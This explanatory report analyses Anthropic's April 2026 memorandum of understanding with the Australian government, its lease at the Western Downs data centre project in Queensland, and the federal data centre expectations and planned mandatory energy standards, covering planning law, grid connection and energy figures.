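# Anthropic's data centre and energy plans for Australia after the April 2026 memorandum of understanding

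## How large data centres are powered, leased and approved in Australia

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, signed a memorandum of understanding (the MOU) with the Australian government on 1 April 2026. The MOU is a statement of intent without legal effect, and Anthropic said at the time that it was "exploring" investments in data centres and energy across the country. In September it signed its first Australian lease, at the Western Downs Digital Park (the Western Downs project), a four-building campus that the Singapore-based developer Zerra DC proposes to build on 725 hectares of farmland near Dalby in Queensland, about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane, at a cost of around A$32 billion. Zerra DC owns the project and is seeking planning permission for it, while Anthropic is a future tenant. Constantin (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Queensland pauses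 Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* that in late November the Queensland government directed the local council to pause its planning decision for 60 business days, which pushes a ruling into 2027.

### Megawatts and gigawatt-hours

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the industry usually gives its size by electrical power, the rate at which it draws electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A thousand megawatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a thousand GWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Engineers size power lines and substations by the megawatts a site may draw at one moment. The gigawatt-hours a site uses over a year determine how many wind or solar farms it would take to generate the same amount.

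A data centre can have several figures in megawatts, which are easy to confuse. Its computing load is the power that its computers alone draw. Its peak demand is the most power that the whole site can draw at once, including cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy that its computers use.

A hypothetical data centre with a computing load of 100 MW would use 876 GWh a year if its computers ran flat out for all 8,760 hours. If cooling and losses in transformers and backup batteries added 263 GWh, the site would use 1,139 GWh in total. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) would be 1,139 divided by 876, or 1.3. At a PUE of 1.0, all the electricity would reach the computers. The site would draw an average of 130 MW over the year, but it might draw 150 MW on a very hot afternoon, when the cooling plant works much harder than on a winter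 night. The grid connection must be able to supply that peak demand.

So multiplying the computing load by the annual PUE gives average power demand, which usually understates the peak. Constantin's figure for the Western Downs project, 1.44 GW, is a planned computing load, so the whole campus would need more power than that.

### Building, leasing or renting

An AI company can get computing capacity by building its own data centre (a first-party data centre), leasing space from a developer, or renting computers from a cloud company. What it owns differs considerably between these options. The table shows the usual arrangements, but individual contracts vary.

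| | Land | Building | Chips | Power contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party data centre | AI company | AI company | AI company | AI company |
| Lease from a developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the AI company | Developer or AI company, depending on the lease |
| Rental from a cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord |

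A company that builds its own data centre carries the whole risk. It has to find the land, get planning permission and a grid connection, and pay for a building that may stand half empty if its plans change. In return, it controls the design and chooses its own electricity supplier.

Under a lease, the developer looks for the site, applies for the permits and bears most of the early risk. The tenant agrees to pay rent and normally installs its own machines in the finished halls. Developers like to sign a large tenant early because lenders are more willing to finance a building that already has one. A lease can therefore come well before planning permission, as it did for Zerra DC's project near Dalby. The investment firm Macquarie Capital backs Zerra DC.

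The landlord can be more than one company. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, describes a partnership between Stockland, an Australian property group, and the data centre operator EdgeConneX to develop, own and operate a group of Australian sites. Stockland contributes land and project management, and EdgeConneX contributes its experience in supplying data centres to cloud and AI companies.

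An AI company is least involved with the site and its power supply when it rents from a cloud company, because it pays to use machines that somebody else has bought, housed and connected. Constantin mentions, alongside the Australian lease, Anthropic's US$45 billion computing deal with Nscale, an AI cloud company. That deal looks like an arrangement of this sort, though the capacity is in the United States.

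An AI company that owns its data centre can meet a promise to use clean power by signing a contract with a new wind farm. A tenant can do this only if the lease lets it buy its own electricity, or if the landlord agrees to buy on the same terms.

### Who decides what

No single Australian authority approves a data centre. States and territories control land use, along with the local councils beneath them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in *NSW Government backs national expectations for new data centres development* that state and territory planning law governs development applications (formal requests for planning permission), whatever guidance the federal government issues.

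Australian states approve data centres differently. New South Wales has a special category for data centres above 15 MW. Queensland has no such category, according to *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland*, by the law firm Gadens. Assessors there must fit each application into an existing use, typically industry or research and technology, under a framework that predates data centres of this size.

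Queensland's Planning Act 2016 provides two assessment routes. In a code assessment, the council checks the proposal against set rules, the public has no formal say, and third parties cannot appeal. In an impact assessment, the applicant must notify the public, anyone may lodge a submission, and the decision-maker may consider any relevant matter. Large data centres typically require impact assessment, so opponents who lodge a valid submission in time may later appeal to the state's Planning and Environment Court without having to show personal harm. Gadens thinks the lack of purpose-built rules for data centres may also make approvals easier to challenge through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

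A state minister can take a planning decision away from a council by using a call-in. The Coordinator-General, a state official who oversees major projects, can also declare a development a Coordinated Project and centralise its assessment, but no data centre had received that status as of August 2026. Gadens identified another possible faster route in a June 2026 bill that created State Strategic Projects, because the draft did not exclude data centres. Parliament has since passed the bill. State Strategic Project status will streamline a project's approvals but will not automatically approve it, according to the Queensland Government's *New laws supercharge Queensland’s critical minerals future*.

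The federal government has a narrower role. Under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act (the EPBC Act), it checks projects for harm to nationally protected species and places. A favourable result does not bind a state or council. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026), on the markets blog Second Order, reports that the Western Downs project cleared a federal check on 25 November 2026. Within days, Queensland had paused the planning decision.

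The federal government also published expectations for data centre developers on 23 March 2026. These create no legal obligations, according to the law firm Astris Law's *Data centre planning approvals Australia*, but federal regulators prioritise projects that align with them.

How much further federal power extends is disputed. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a legal requirement for large data centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out (Gadens, *Data centre planning and approvals*). Queensland refused to agree. By late August the federal government was preparing to legislate regardless, which raised constitutional questions, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*. It took a softer line on location, seeking an agreement with the states to keep data centres away from homes, schools and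 prime farmland (The New Daily, *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres*, 2026). That choice fits the usual division of powers, in which energy standards are arguably a federal matter and zoning is plainly a state one.

Grid connection is a separate process, handled by the companies that own the power lines. In Queensland, Powerlink owns the high-voltage network, and Gadens advises developers to approach it early. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system and plans for its growth, works with the network companies on new connections and helps maintain the technical standards that keep the system stable.

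According to AEMO's *Digital demand surge*, large data centres currently aim to switch on about two years after applying for a connection, and then take another five to ten years to reach full use. Allens is less optimistic, arguing that the connection rules were not designed for a queue of very large customers, assessments are slow, and spare capacity is often in the wrong place. Planning and connection also run in parallel with little coordination, so a developer can hold a planning permit and still be waiting for a substation, which Astris Law warns can stall projects.

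### The size of the industry

Reuters, as cited by Constantin, puts Australia's operating capacity at about 1.6 GW across 163 data centres and cites a forecast of 3.9 GW by 2030. Both figures match an October 2026 report by the industry association Data Centres Australia and the market research firm DC Byte. Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026) covers that report in more detail and adds that the 3.9 GW would be spread across 260 facilities. It calls the 3.9 GW a pipeline, which looks like a mistake, because the figure updates a forecast of *operational* capacity. The previous edition, DC Byte's *Australian Data Centre Forecast Report* (2026), published in April, forecast 3.2 GW of operational capacity by 2030.

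These figures are all computing loads. *Australia's digital infrastructure challenge*, by the consultancy BCG, gives about 1.8 GW installed in 2025, whereas DC Byte counted 1.4 GW in operation at the end of that year. The gap could be explained entirely by cooling, if BCG included the power for it, but BCG may instead have counted different sites.

Data centres use much less electricity than their capacity figures suggest. Computers with a load of 1.6 GW would use about 14 TWh a year at full power, before any cooling. Australia's data centres used 5.2 TWh in the financial year to June 2026, including cooling, according to Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), a forecast made jointly with AEMO. The comparison is rough because capacity grew during the year, but that growth can't explain such a wide gap. Operators build and reserve power for customers who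 arrive later. On average, data centres used only about 27% of their grid connection capacity, according to AEMO's *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (2026).

AEMO's numbers cover the National Electricity Market, the grid that serves eastern and south-eastern Australia, where data centres used around 3% of electricity last year. In its central scenario, their use triples to about 15 TWh by the 2030 financial year and reaches about 34 TWh, or 13% of consumption, by 2036. Oxford Economics' figures for 2036 range from 15.1 TWh in the slow-growth case to 52.5 TWh in the fast one. It attributes the uncertainty after 2030 mainly to which proposed projects will go ahead.

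The Western Downs project's planned computing load equals nine-tenths of the total now operating in Australia. Only four existing data centres exceed 100 MW, Information Age reports, and this one would have more than 1,400 MW. Queensland has little experience with the industry. The state accounted for 1% of data centre demand in AEMO's figures, which works out at an average draw of less than 10 MW. The finished campus would equal more than 60% of the national growth forecast in the October report by 2030. Because the same forecast includes 97 new facilities, the forecasters probably do not expect the whole campus to be running by then.

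Proposals on this scale are common. AEMO lists 225 data centre projects in development with a combined 67 GW. For comparison, all the power stations in the eastern market total about 77 GW, according to *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026). Much of the listed capacity will never be built. Of the projects under development in AEMO's 2025 outlook, 36% have since fallen through. Some developers request a connection before they have customers or permits, and several may be chasing the same customer. Oxford Economics examined 44 GW of connection requests for AEMO and judged six of every seven megawatts to be "phantom demand" (*Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’*, 2025).

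Data Centres Australia and DC Byte classify projects more strictly. According to Sean, their October report put the total pipeline at 26.8 GW, of which 5.2 GW is "committed" and only 0.4 GW is under construction. Information Age describes a committed project as one with both planning approval and financial backing. The Western Downs project has a prominent tenant and an investment firm behind it, but it does not meet that definition because it lacks planning approval.

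## What was signed and announced on 1 April 2026

On 1 April 2026 the Australian government and Anthropic each published a text about their new agreement, and several press reports conflated the two. The government published the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), which Tim Ayres, the federal industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed in Canberra that day. The memorandum contains no pledge to invest. It uses the word "investment" only once, in a clause where Anthropic commits to upholding Australian laws and values "so as to maintain strong social licence" (public acceptance) "for investment".

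The words about data centre spending come from Anthropic's own announcement, where Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "exploring investments in data center infrastructure and energy throughout the country", in line with the federal expectations. It named no amount, site, capacity or date.

Three weeks earlier, when it announced that it would open an office in Sydney, Anthropic had already said it was exploring ways to expand its computing capacity in Australia. It was considering space in its partners' existing facilities and was in "early conversations" about longer-term infrastructure in the region. In April, it said it was exploring energy as well.

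The wording became firmer in press reports. Reuters' *Anthropic to sign deal with Australia on AI safety and economic data* (2026) reported that Anthropic "would also target investments" in data centres and energy. That sentence directly follows a list of things the company would do under the agreement, so a reader could easily conclude that the MOU covered data centre spending. The trade publication Mediaweek went further, reporting "financial commitments to renewable energy infrastructure". The only evidence it quoted was a sentence from the MOU that commits no money and only recognises that expanding the energy supply is important.

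### The "$555bn deal"

The same article, Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal*, valued the agreement at A$555 billion. Mediaweek seems to have mistaken Anthropic's valuation for the value of the agreement. Anthropic raised US$30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of US$380 billion, and The Australian Financial Review's *AI Giant Anthropic Signs Up to Australia’s Data Centre Ground Rules* (2026) described the MOU as an agreement between the government and a "$US380 billion ($555 billion) tech giant".

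A Financial Review article published a week earlier, which Treasury (2026) later released with its briefing papers, converts the same valuation to A$537 billion because it uses a different exchange rate. Both figures are far too large to be the value of a data centre deal, since A$555 billion is about seventeen times the estimated cost of the Western Downs project. Rintoul's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* is vaguer but still wrong, because the MOU contains no sum of money.

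The only sum Anthropic announced for research was A$3 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of Claude through the interface that lets other software call the model. It is giving the credits to the Australian National University, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Curtin University. Anthropic called this "an investment", the same word it used for data centres that it might or might not build. It had also launched a scheme that Monday to give eligible startups up to US$50,000 each in credits, but did not state a total.

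### The clauses on infrastructure

Four clauses of the MOU bear on data centres and their power supply. In clause 3.2, Anthropic acknowledges that Australia needs more electricity and more power lines. The clause gives priority to firmed renewables, meaning wind and solar power backed by storage or other plant to make supply dependable. Anthropic also "welcomes opportunities" to engage with the government on planning this infrastructure. The clause does not require Anthropic to build, buy or pay for anything, or the government to offer it any opportunities. Anthropic would probably breach it only by refusing every invitation to talk.

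Clause 3.3 is the firmest of the four. Under it, Anthropic "supports" the federal expectations and "will align its Australian operations" with them. The expectations are public and include energy, water and local jobs, so an outsider could judge a data centre against them. But the MOU appoints nobody to do this and requires no report from Anthropic.

The phrase "its Australian operations" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a data centre that Anthropic builds and runs. It less clearly covers a campus like the Western Downs project, where Anthropic would be a tenant and the landlord would make many of the decisions about power and water. The federal expectations apply directly to Zerra DC as a developer, but it is not a party to the MOU. If the campus did not meet the expectations on water, for example, Anthropic could argue that the failure was in its landlord's operations rather than its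 own, and the government could reply that Anthropic chose the landlord.

Under clause 4.1, both sides intend to forecast the infrastructure that advanced AI will need in Australia and the wider region, and to collaborate on "sustainable solutions". A forecast could help Australia's grid planners, who have trouble telling real data centre projects from speculative ones, because a large AI company knows more than they do about its own future demand. But the clause has no deadline, and neither side has to publish a forecast, so the public would have no way of knowing if they never produced one.

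In clause 5.2, on access to computing, Anthropic "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits to local industry and researchers" by letting them use its infrastructure, and it will support skills development for workers. One small step would satisfy this wording, and the clause does not specify how much access they would get or at what price. The meaning of "its infrastructure" is also unclear, because Anthropic had no data centre of its own in Australia. The term could mean Claude, in which case the A$3 million in credits might already count, or it could mean computers in Australian buildings, in which case Anthropic could not offer access until there were some.

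The MOU provides for technical exchanges between Anthropic and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic will explore working with Australian universities. In its announcement, the company specifically promised joint safety evaluations and data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude.

Under its closing terms, the MOU "is not intended to have legal effect", so neither side could sue the other for ignoring it. It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in federal procurement, grant programs or regulatory decisions. The government remains free to make similar arrangements with other companies, and neither party is committed to any future arrangement. If Anthropic broke a promise, the consequences would be political. Ministers could criticise it in public or lose interest in working with it, which might matter to a company that wants to do business with the government.

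The MOU's term on regulatory decisions is relevant to the project near Dalby, where signing gave Anthropic no advantage. A developer can seek priority from federal regulators without an MOU, and the planning decision is not a federal one.

### What ministers made of it

Ayres described the agreement in stronger terms than those he had signed. He announced it jointly with Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026). The release quotes him as saying that the government and Anthropic were working together to harness AI responsibly, "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". In the MOU, Anthropic only acknowledges that Australia needs more generation and transmission, and says it is happy to discuss that need.

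Read generously, Ayres's sentence describes an aim of the partnership, but anyone who had not read the MOU would probably think the investment had been agreed. The release is more precise elsewhere. It welcomes Anthropic's commitment to align "any future Australian operations" with the expectations, and "any" correctly allows for there being none.

Treasurer Jim Chalmers also said that the expectations had been part of the agreement, according to Rintoul, and that the government wanted the "massive interest" in data centres to come with obligations. Clause 3.3 does bring the expectations into the MOU, but neither document is legally binding, so "obligations" is too strong a word. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes agreements of this kind on its website as "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements".

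The memorandum's lack of legal force drew criticism on the day. *'Better world'*, Wong and Shteyman's report for the news agency AAP, says that Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, urged the government to put real funding into AI instead of relying on a non-binding memorandum. He also said that an agreement with Anthropic does nothing to make Google's or OpenAI's models safe. For comparison, the report mentions the data centre infrastructure deal that the federal government and Amazon Web Services announced in June 2025, which had a figure of A$20 billion from the start.

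### What the two sides wanted

Several federal departments have since released papers about the agreement under freedom of information law, which allows officials to withhold some of the contents. The most useful is a brief that officials wrote for Ayres and Charlton before they and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met Amodei on the morning of 1 April. The fullest set is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026).

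Under the heading "What we want", officials listed three aims. Ministers should encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia in line with the national interest, recognise the signing of the MOU, and stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Anthropic's list had two items, one of which the department blacked out. The other was that Amodei wanted to discuss his views on AI development and investment opportunities in Australia. In the suggested talking points, officials described the MOU as "a good start" and wrote that the government wanted to "turn intent into action" on investment, safety and research, so they evidently did not think they had secured any investment yet.

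They expected the MOU to work like a "head agreement", a general document under which departments might later negotiate more detailed ones. Treasury officials used the word "umbrella" for the same idea. The industry department gave AI safety and public servants' use of AI as examples of possible follow-up agreements. It did not include data centres, which the brief covers in a separate passage.

In that passage, officials wrote that Anthropic was drawn to Australia by "the potential for cost-effective renewable energy". They also wrote that the company had extended to Australia its American pledge to pay its share of grid costs. The MOU does not include that pledge. Officials noted that Anthropic was so far building first-party data centres only in the United States, so it was more likely to start in Australia with a lease.

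The industry department withheld the next line of the brief, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released it in *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). According to that line, Anthropic had indicated that Australia was "high on its list of places to build data centres" because it wanted to spread its sites beyond the United States to democratic countries that share its values. "Build" may mean that Anthropic was considering data centres of its own in Australia. But the wording comes from officials paraphrasing a company that was courting them, and the deal that followed in September was a lease.

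The industry department blacked out further lines on data centres in the brief, mostly under an exemption for information given to the government in confidence. It also withheld three pages that follow a short biography of Amodei and, citing possible damage to international relations, everything under the heading "Sensitivities". A separate three-page document in the same release is blank because the department judged its contents commercially valuable. Anthropic may therefore have told officials more about sites, sizes or conditions than the public knows, but the signed MOU, which is public in full, does not commit the company to any such details.

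AFP's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* quotes a brief that Treasury officials prepared for Chalmers before his own meeting with Amodei that afternoon. The officials expected Anthropic to say that its investment in developing AI models in Australia, and in related infrastructure such as data centres, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Australian law generally requires AI developers to get permission before they train models on copyrighted works, and in October 2025 the government ruled out an exception for them.

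The MOU does not mention copyright. Amodei played the issue down in public. Mediaweek reported that he told a forum in Canberra he had not come to "try and convince you to change your mind on this". It is unclear how much of Anthropic's plans the condition covered. As AFP quotes it, the condition concerns developing models, and a data centre that only runs finished models would raise the copyright question less directly. But the Financial Review article in Treasury's papers describes copyright law as a hurdle to both.

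### How the text came about

The talks took more than seven months. Charlton met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025, and by November the two sides were discussing an MOU. Relations were friendly enough that an adviser to Ayres emailed Anthropic an embargoed copy of the National AI Plan, the government's AI strategy, the day before its release in December. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released that email with other correspondence.

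The government was considering agreements with other AI companies as well as Anthropic. On 3 February 2026 an official sent final drafts to other departments and asked for objections within two days. The subject line, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) left visible, refers to "MOUs with leading AI companies", but the names of any other companies are blacked out.

The general text was nearly finished by then. On 6 February Charlton's office told Anthropic that it had accepted the company's changes "with only two minor exceptions", and five days later it reported in-principle support across the government. The main question left was timing. Officials considered announcing the agreement at an AI summit in India later that month, but worried that it would be overlooked there, and suggested late March to coincide with Amodei's visit.

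Charlton met Amodei at the summit in New Delhi on 18 February. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), a brief for the meeting, is the clearest account of what Australia wanted. Officials wanted Anthropic to make "major investments" that would benefit the country, "including being additive to the energy grid". They also wanted to know whether the company would repeat its American commitments on grid costs, new power generation and support for local communities. The department blacked out what Anthropic wanted in return.

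None of this became a firm promise in the MOU. Since the text was nearly final before the two men met, officials may have been pursuing investment separately. In early March an Anthropic employee mentioned an upcoming conversation with the department's infrastructure team "around commitments". Later that month the company offered meetings with colleagues "involved in our datacenter investments", according to emails in another release by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). So Anthropic already had people working on data centre investment when it announced that it was exploring it, though the emails do not identify any project.

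Clause 3.3, the promise to follow the federal expectations, seems to have been added in the last three weeks of the talks, and the government asked for it. It is the only one of the four infrastructure clauses that an outsider could really check. On 10 March Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary at the industry department, wrote to Anthropic that he would like to discuss how the proposed expectations "can be recognised in the MOU" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei*, 2026). The next day a colleague asked for a suggested edit to the text.

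Writer and his colleagues met Anthropic on 12 March and agreed to send it a draft of the expectations, but set no date. The next day he circulated an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed. A deed is normally binding, unlike the MOU. The department withheld the deed's contents, and the released papers do not show whether anyone signed it.

The government published the expectations on 23 March, nine days before the signing. According to officials' notes for the ministers' brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had consulted Anthropic while developing them. Such consultation is common and not improper in itself, but it gave Anthropic a chance to influence the standard it then promised to meet. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether the company asked for changes or got any.

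## The National AI Plan and the federal rules for data centres

The federal expectations that Anthropic promised to follow in clause 3.3 of the MOU grew out of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (December 2025). The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Data centres come under the first goal. The department argues that Australia is a good place to build them because it has land, stable laws, renewable energy potential, access to advanced chips and submarine cables to the rest of the region.

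The largest investment figure in the Plan is "more than $100 billion", the amount that projects announced between 2023 and 2025 "could scale up to". Three announcements could account for nearly all of it. Microsoft announced A$5 billion in October 2023, and Amazon A$20 billion in June 2025. In October 2025 the data centre company Firmus announced an initial A$4.5 billion for its Project Southgate, which it said might grow to A$73.3 billion. At their largest, the three investments total A$98.3 billion, three quarters of it from Southgate. If Firmus builds only the initial stage, the total drops to A$29.5 billion.

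Actual investment has been much smaller. Australia attracted A$10 billion for data centres in 2024, second only to the United States. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investment bank, expects A$85 billion to A$135 billion of investment over the next decade, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for ‘national interest’ data centres*. That is roughly the 2024 rate continued for ten years. The Western Downs project, at about A$32 billion, would be 24% to 38% of that total.

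The government offers little money. The Plan lists more than A$460 million of existing funding for AI, mostly research grants, and earmarks none of it for building data centres. It also discloses that federal bodies such as the Future Fund are linked to about 47% of the ownership of CDC, an Australian data centre company that the Plan presents as a model of sustainability. The government therefore has an indirect financial interest in the industry it is setting rules for. It can mainly offer foreign developers help with approvals, through two existing services for large investors, the Investor Front Door and the Major Project Facilitation Agency.

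It also promised national data centre principles, which it was developing "in partnership with the states and territories". These would set expectations for sustainability, including new renewable energy and efficient cooling. The federal government was "exploring opportunities" to coordinate approvals with the states for projects that met the principles. It had not committed to doing so, although faster approvals would have made the principles attractive to developers.

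The industry welcomed the idea of national principles. Belinda Dennett, chief executive of the association Data Centres Australia, supported them but said alignment with the states would be important, according to W.Media's *Equinix backs tech-agnostic data centre principles in Australia’s National AI Plan*. The law firm White & Case was less enthusiastic, and its *Australia’s National AI Plan* points out that the Plan proposes no reforms to address existing bottlenecks in planning, environmental reviews and network investment.

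### The five expectations

The Australian Government published the principles on 23 March 2026 under the title *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The document is federal, and the government wrote that it would work with the states to put the expectations into their own processes. It applies to new and expanded data centres, including sites that rent space to several customers and large AI computing centres. It exempts small local facilities and data centres that a business runs on its own premises, but sets no megawatt threshold for "small".

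The five expectations consist almost entirely of things that operators "should" do or are "expected" to do. None of them contains the word "must" or a number.

**National interest.** Data centres are "expected to consider and contribute to Australia's interest", including national security and control over Australian data. Operators should act in good faith, talk openly with local communities and keep harm to them low "wherever possible". Most of these expectations are too general for an operator to fail, but an auditor could check whether operators meet the security ones, which are to protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions and prevent unauthorised access to buildings and systems.

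**Energy.** This is the most detailed expectation and the one with the largest cost attached. New data centres should not push up energy prices, and they should contribute to Australia's move to clean power. To do so, they should

- offset their demand with "new and additional clean energy generation and/or storage";
- pay "their share" of the cost of power lines;
- use industry-leading technology to keep energy use and emissions down;
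- help keep the grid stable, for example by using less power at peak times and sharing data on their consumption.

A developer would clearly meet the first point by signing a long contract with an unbuilt wind farm large enough to generate as much electricity in a year as the data centre used. Much weaker efforts might also meet it. The words "and/or storage" would let a developer offer only a battery, which generates no electricity. The government also does not specify how much of the demand a developer should offset, or over what period. A solar farm can match a data centre's consumption over a year while supplying nothing at night, when the data centre still needs power. "Their share" of network costs is equally unclear, because a new power line usually serves other customers too and somebody has to decide how to split the cost.

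In the same passage, the government says it does not welcome "non-genuine" proposals that clog the approval system. This statement is aimed at the speculative connection requests that make up most of the queue, but it includes no test for distinguishing them from genuine ones.

**Water.** Operators should use efficient cooling and, "where possible", water that is unfit for drinking. They should consult water utilities, communities and First Nations peoples early about locations and sources, plan for drought, and pay their share of pipes and delivery. They should also publish "ongoing transparent reporting" of how much water they use. Reporting is the easiest part to verify, because it only involves checking whether an operator has published the figures. But there is no limit on water use, so a site could report using a great deal and still meet that part.

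**Jobs and skills.** Operators should create "fair, safe, secure and well-paid jobs" and train Australian workers, including through apprenticeships. The government expects them to work with unions, training providers and other employers on skill shortages. An apprenticeship scheme with named partners would be good evidence of compliance. The document doesn't specify how many jobs or apprenticeships are required, so a scheme for ten people at a very large campus would arguably be enough.

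**Research and local capability.** This expectation applies to a narrower group, "providers of large-scale compute", for which the government gives the examples of hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips). These providers should give Australian startups, researchers, small innovative businesses and charities access to computing "on favourable terms". A discounted allocation of computing time would count, and the company decides the size of the discount. When providers make a major investment, they should also station engineers and researchers in Australia and buy from local suppliers.

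At a leased campus, this expectation would apply more naturally to the tenant, which normally owns the computers, than to a landlord such as Zerra DC. Anthropic sells access to its models and is neither a typical hyperscaler nor a neocloud, but the government's wording is broad enough to include it. The MOU's separate promise on computing access partly covers this gap.

### What priority is worth

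The federal government can't refuse a project simply because it falls short of the expectations, but it "will prioritise" the proposals that match them most closely. Federal regulators will not prioritise energy-intensive proposals that don't match them. National Account's *Australia tells data centres to play by its rules* describes the effect of the expectations in the same way.

The document does not list the "Commonwealth regulatory assessments" it refers to. The most obvious is the environmental check under the EPBC Act. Another may be foreign investment review, since the National AI Plan notes that some investments in the sector may need one. If two developers applied for an environmental check in the same month and only one had a contract for new wind power, officials would be expected to turn to that developer's application first. Both applications would face the same legal test for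 harm to protected species, and the second developer could still pass it, but later.

Delay can be expensive for a developer that has borrowed money or promised a tenant a completion date. W.Media's *Australian government sets national expectations for data centres* (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto filter" for new proposals, which seems right for projects that need a difficult federal approval. A project that needs no federal approval, or only a quick one, has much less to lose. Federal priority also doesn't move a project up the queue at a council or a network company unless the state has adopted the expectations too.

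The government did not publish a scoring system either, so a developer with excellent plans for apprentices and poor ones for water can't work out in advance how its application will rank. HWL Ebsworth's *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* (2026) adds that the government ties a project's "social licence" to the expectations. That gives ministers grounds to criticise a developer who ignores the expectations, but some developers could live with this political penalty.

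In their joint release *An Australian approach to AI*, ministers Ayres, Bowen and Charlton presented the expectations as a way to make investing easier by sending consistent signals. Less than four months later, the government decided it wanted a law.

### From expectations to mandatory standards

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the change on 15 July 2026 in a speech at the University of Sydney. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said a set of Australian Standards for AI would bring the March expectations into one "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework. He set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design, and said the government aimed to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

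His main argument was that a country with the land and energy AI companies need has some bargaining power, but only before construction. He said Australia could not let companies build "whatever they want, wherever they want" and then try to reopen negotiations.

The table compares the March expectations with what Albanese announced in the speech and the accompanying media release, also called *AI in Australia's interests*.

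| | Expectations, March 2026 | Planned standards, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New power supply | Secure new clean generation "and/or storage" to offset demand | Legal obligation to underwrite new supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as the site takes out |
| Grid costs | Cover "their share" of network costs | Pay the "full share" of grid connection, with no costs passed on to homes or businesses |
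| Flexible demand | Help stabilise the grid, including through flexible demand | Reduce power when needed |
| Water | Minimise use, report it and cover their share of infrastructure costs | Minimise use and pay for any additional water infrastructure |
| Location | Consult early on suitable locations and water sources | Clear rules on where large data centres are built |

The change in the first row matters most. Underwriting a power plant means guaranteeing it enough income for lenders to finance its construction, usually by agreeing to buy its output for many years. The data centre does not have to own the plant or be next to it. The hypothetical site in the first section, which used 1,139 GWh a year, would need contracts with new plants that generate at least that much. A battery alone would no longer be enough. Albanese said that data centres would be "net-generators, not net-users" and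 would build new renewable generation and firming.

Forecasts of higher electricity prices and faster data centre growth help explain the hurry. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation found that, without additional renewables and storage, data centres could raise wholesale electricity prices by 26% in New South Wales and 23% in Victoria by 2035, mainly because gas plants would run more often at peak times. PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia’s clean energy* reports those figures. In August AEMO forecast that data centres would reach the 13% share in 2036, having previously expected this to happen after 2050, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026).

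### The renewables requirement

Before the speech, on 8 May 2026, the energy and climate ministers of the federal, state and territory governments agreed that data centres should pay for enough additional renewable generation and firming "to fully offset their electricity demand". Every jurisdiction except Queensland supported this, according to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules tying data centre growth* (2026). The ministers then asked the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the electricity market's rules, to find "regulatory pathways" to require it, according to the commission's summary for ministers (AEMC, 2026).

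In its advice, delivered on 28 July, the commission recommended certificates, as PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework* (2026) explains. Under an existing federal scheme, a renewable power plant can create a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A data centre would have to obtain enough certificates from new plants to match its consumption. The hypothetical site would need about 1.14 million a year.

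This condition is the core of the proposal. If certificates from old plants counted, a data centre could buy them from a ten-year-old wind farm and call itself renewable. The wind farm's owner would earn a little more, but coal and gas plants would have to supply the extra demand. Requiring new plants is meant to prevent this, though it can be hard to prove that a plant would not have been built anyway. In its detailed assessment, AEMC (2026) accepts that there are different ways to define "additional" and wants governments to agree on one with industry.

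Certificates alone also do not ensure supply on a still winter night. The commission therefore recommended a "regulatory hook" that would let governments require data centres to contract for firming, and easier connection agreements for sites that can reduce their demand or that share a location with generation. AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way* (2026) does not present a finished design and leaves governments to decide whether to use legislation, new electricity rules or both.

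Energy ministers met on the day they received the advice and agreed to develop rule changes that would treat data centres as "market participants", bringing them directly under the electricity rules. This time the Northern Territory joined Queensland in objecting, according to Argus' *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (2026). The changes were due back before ministers in September.

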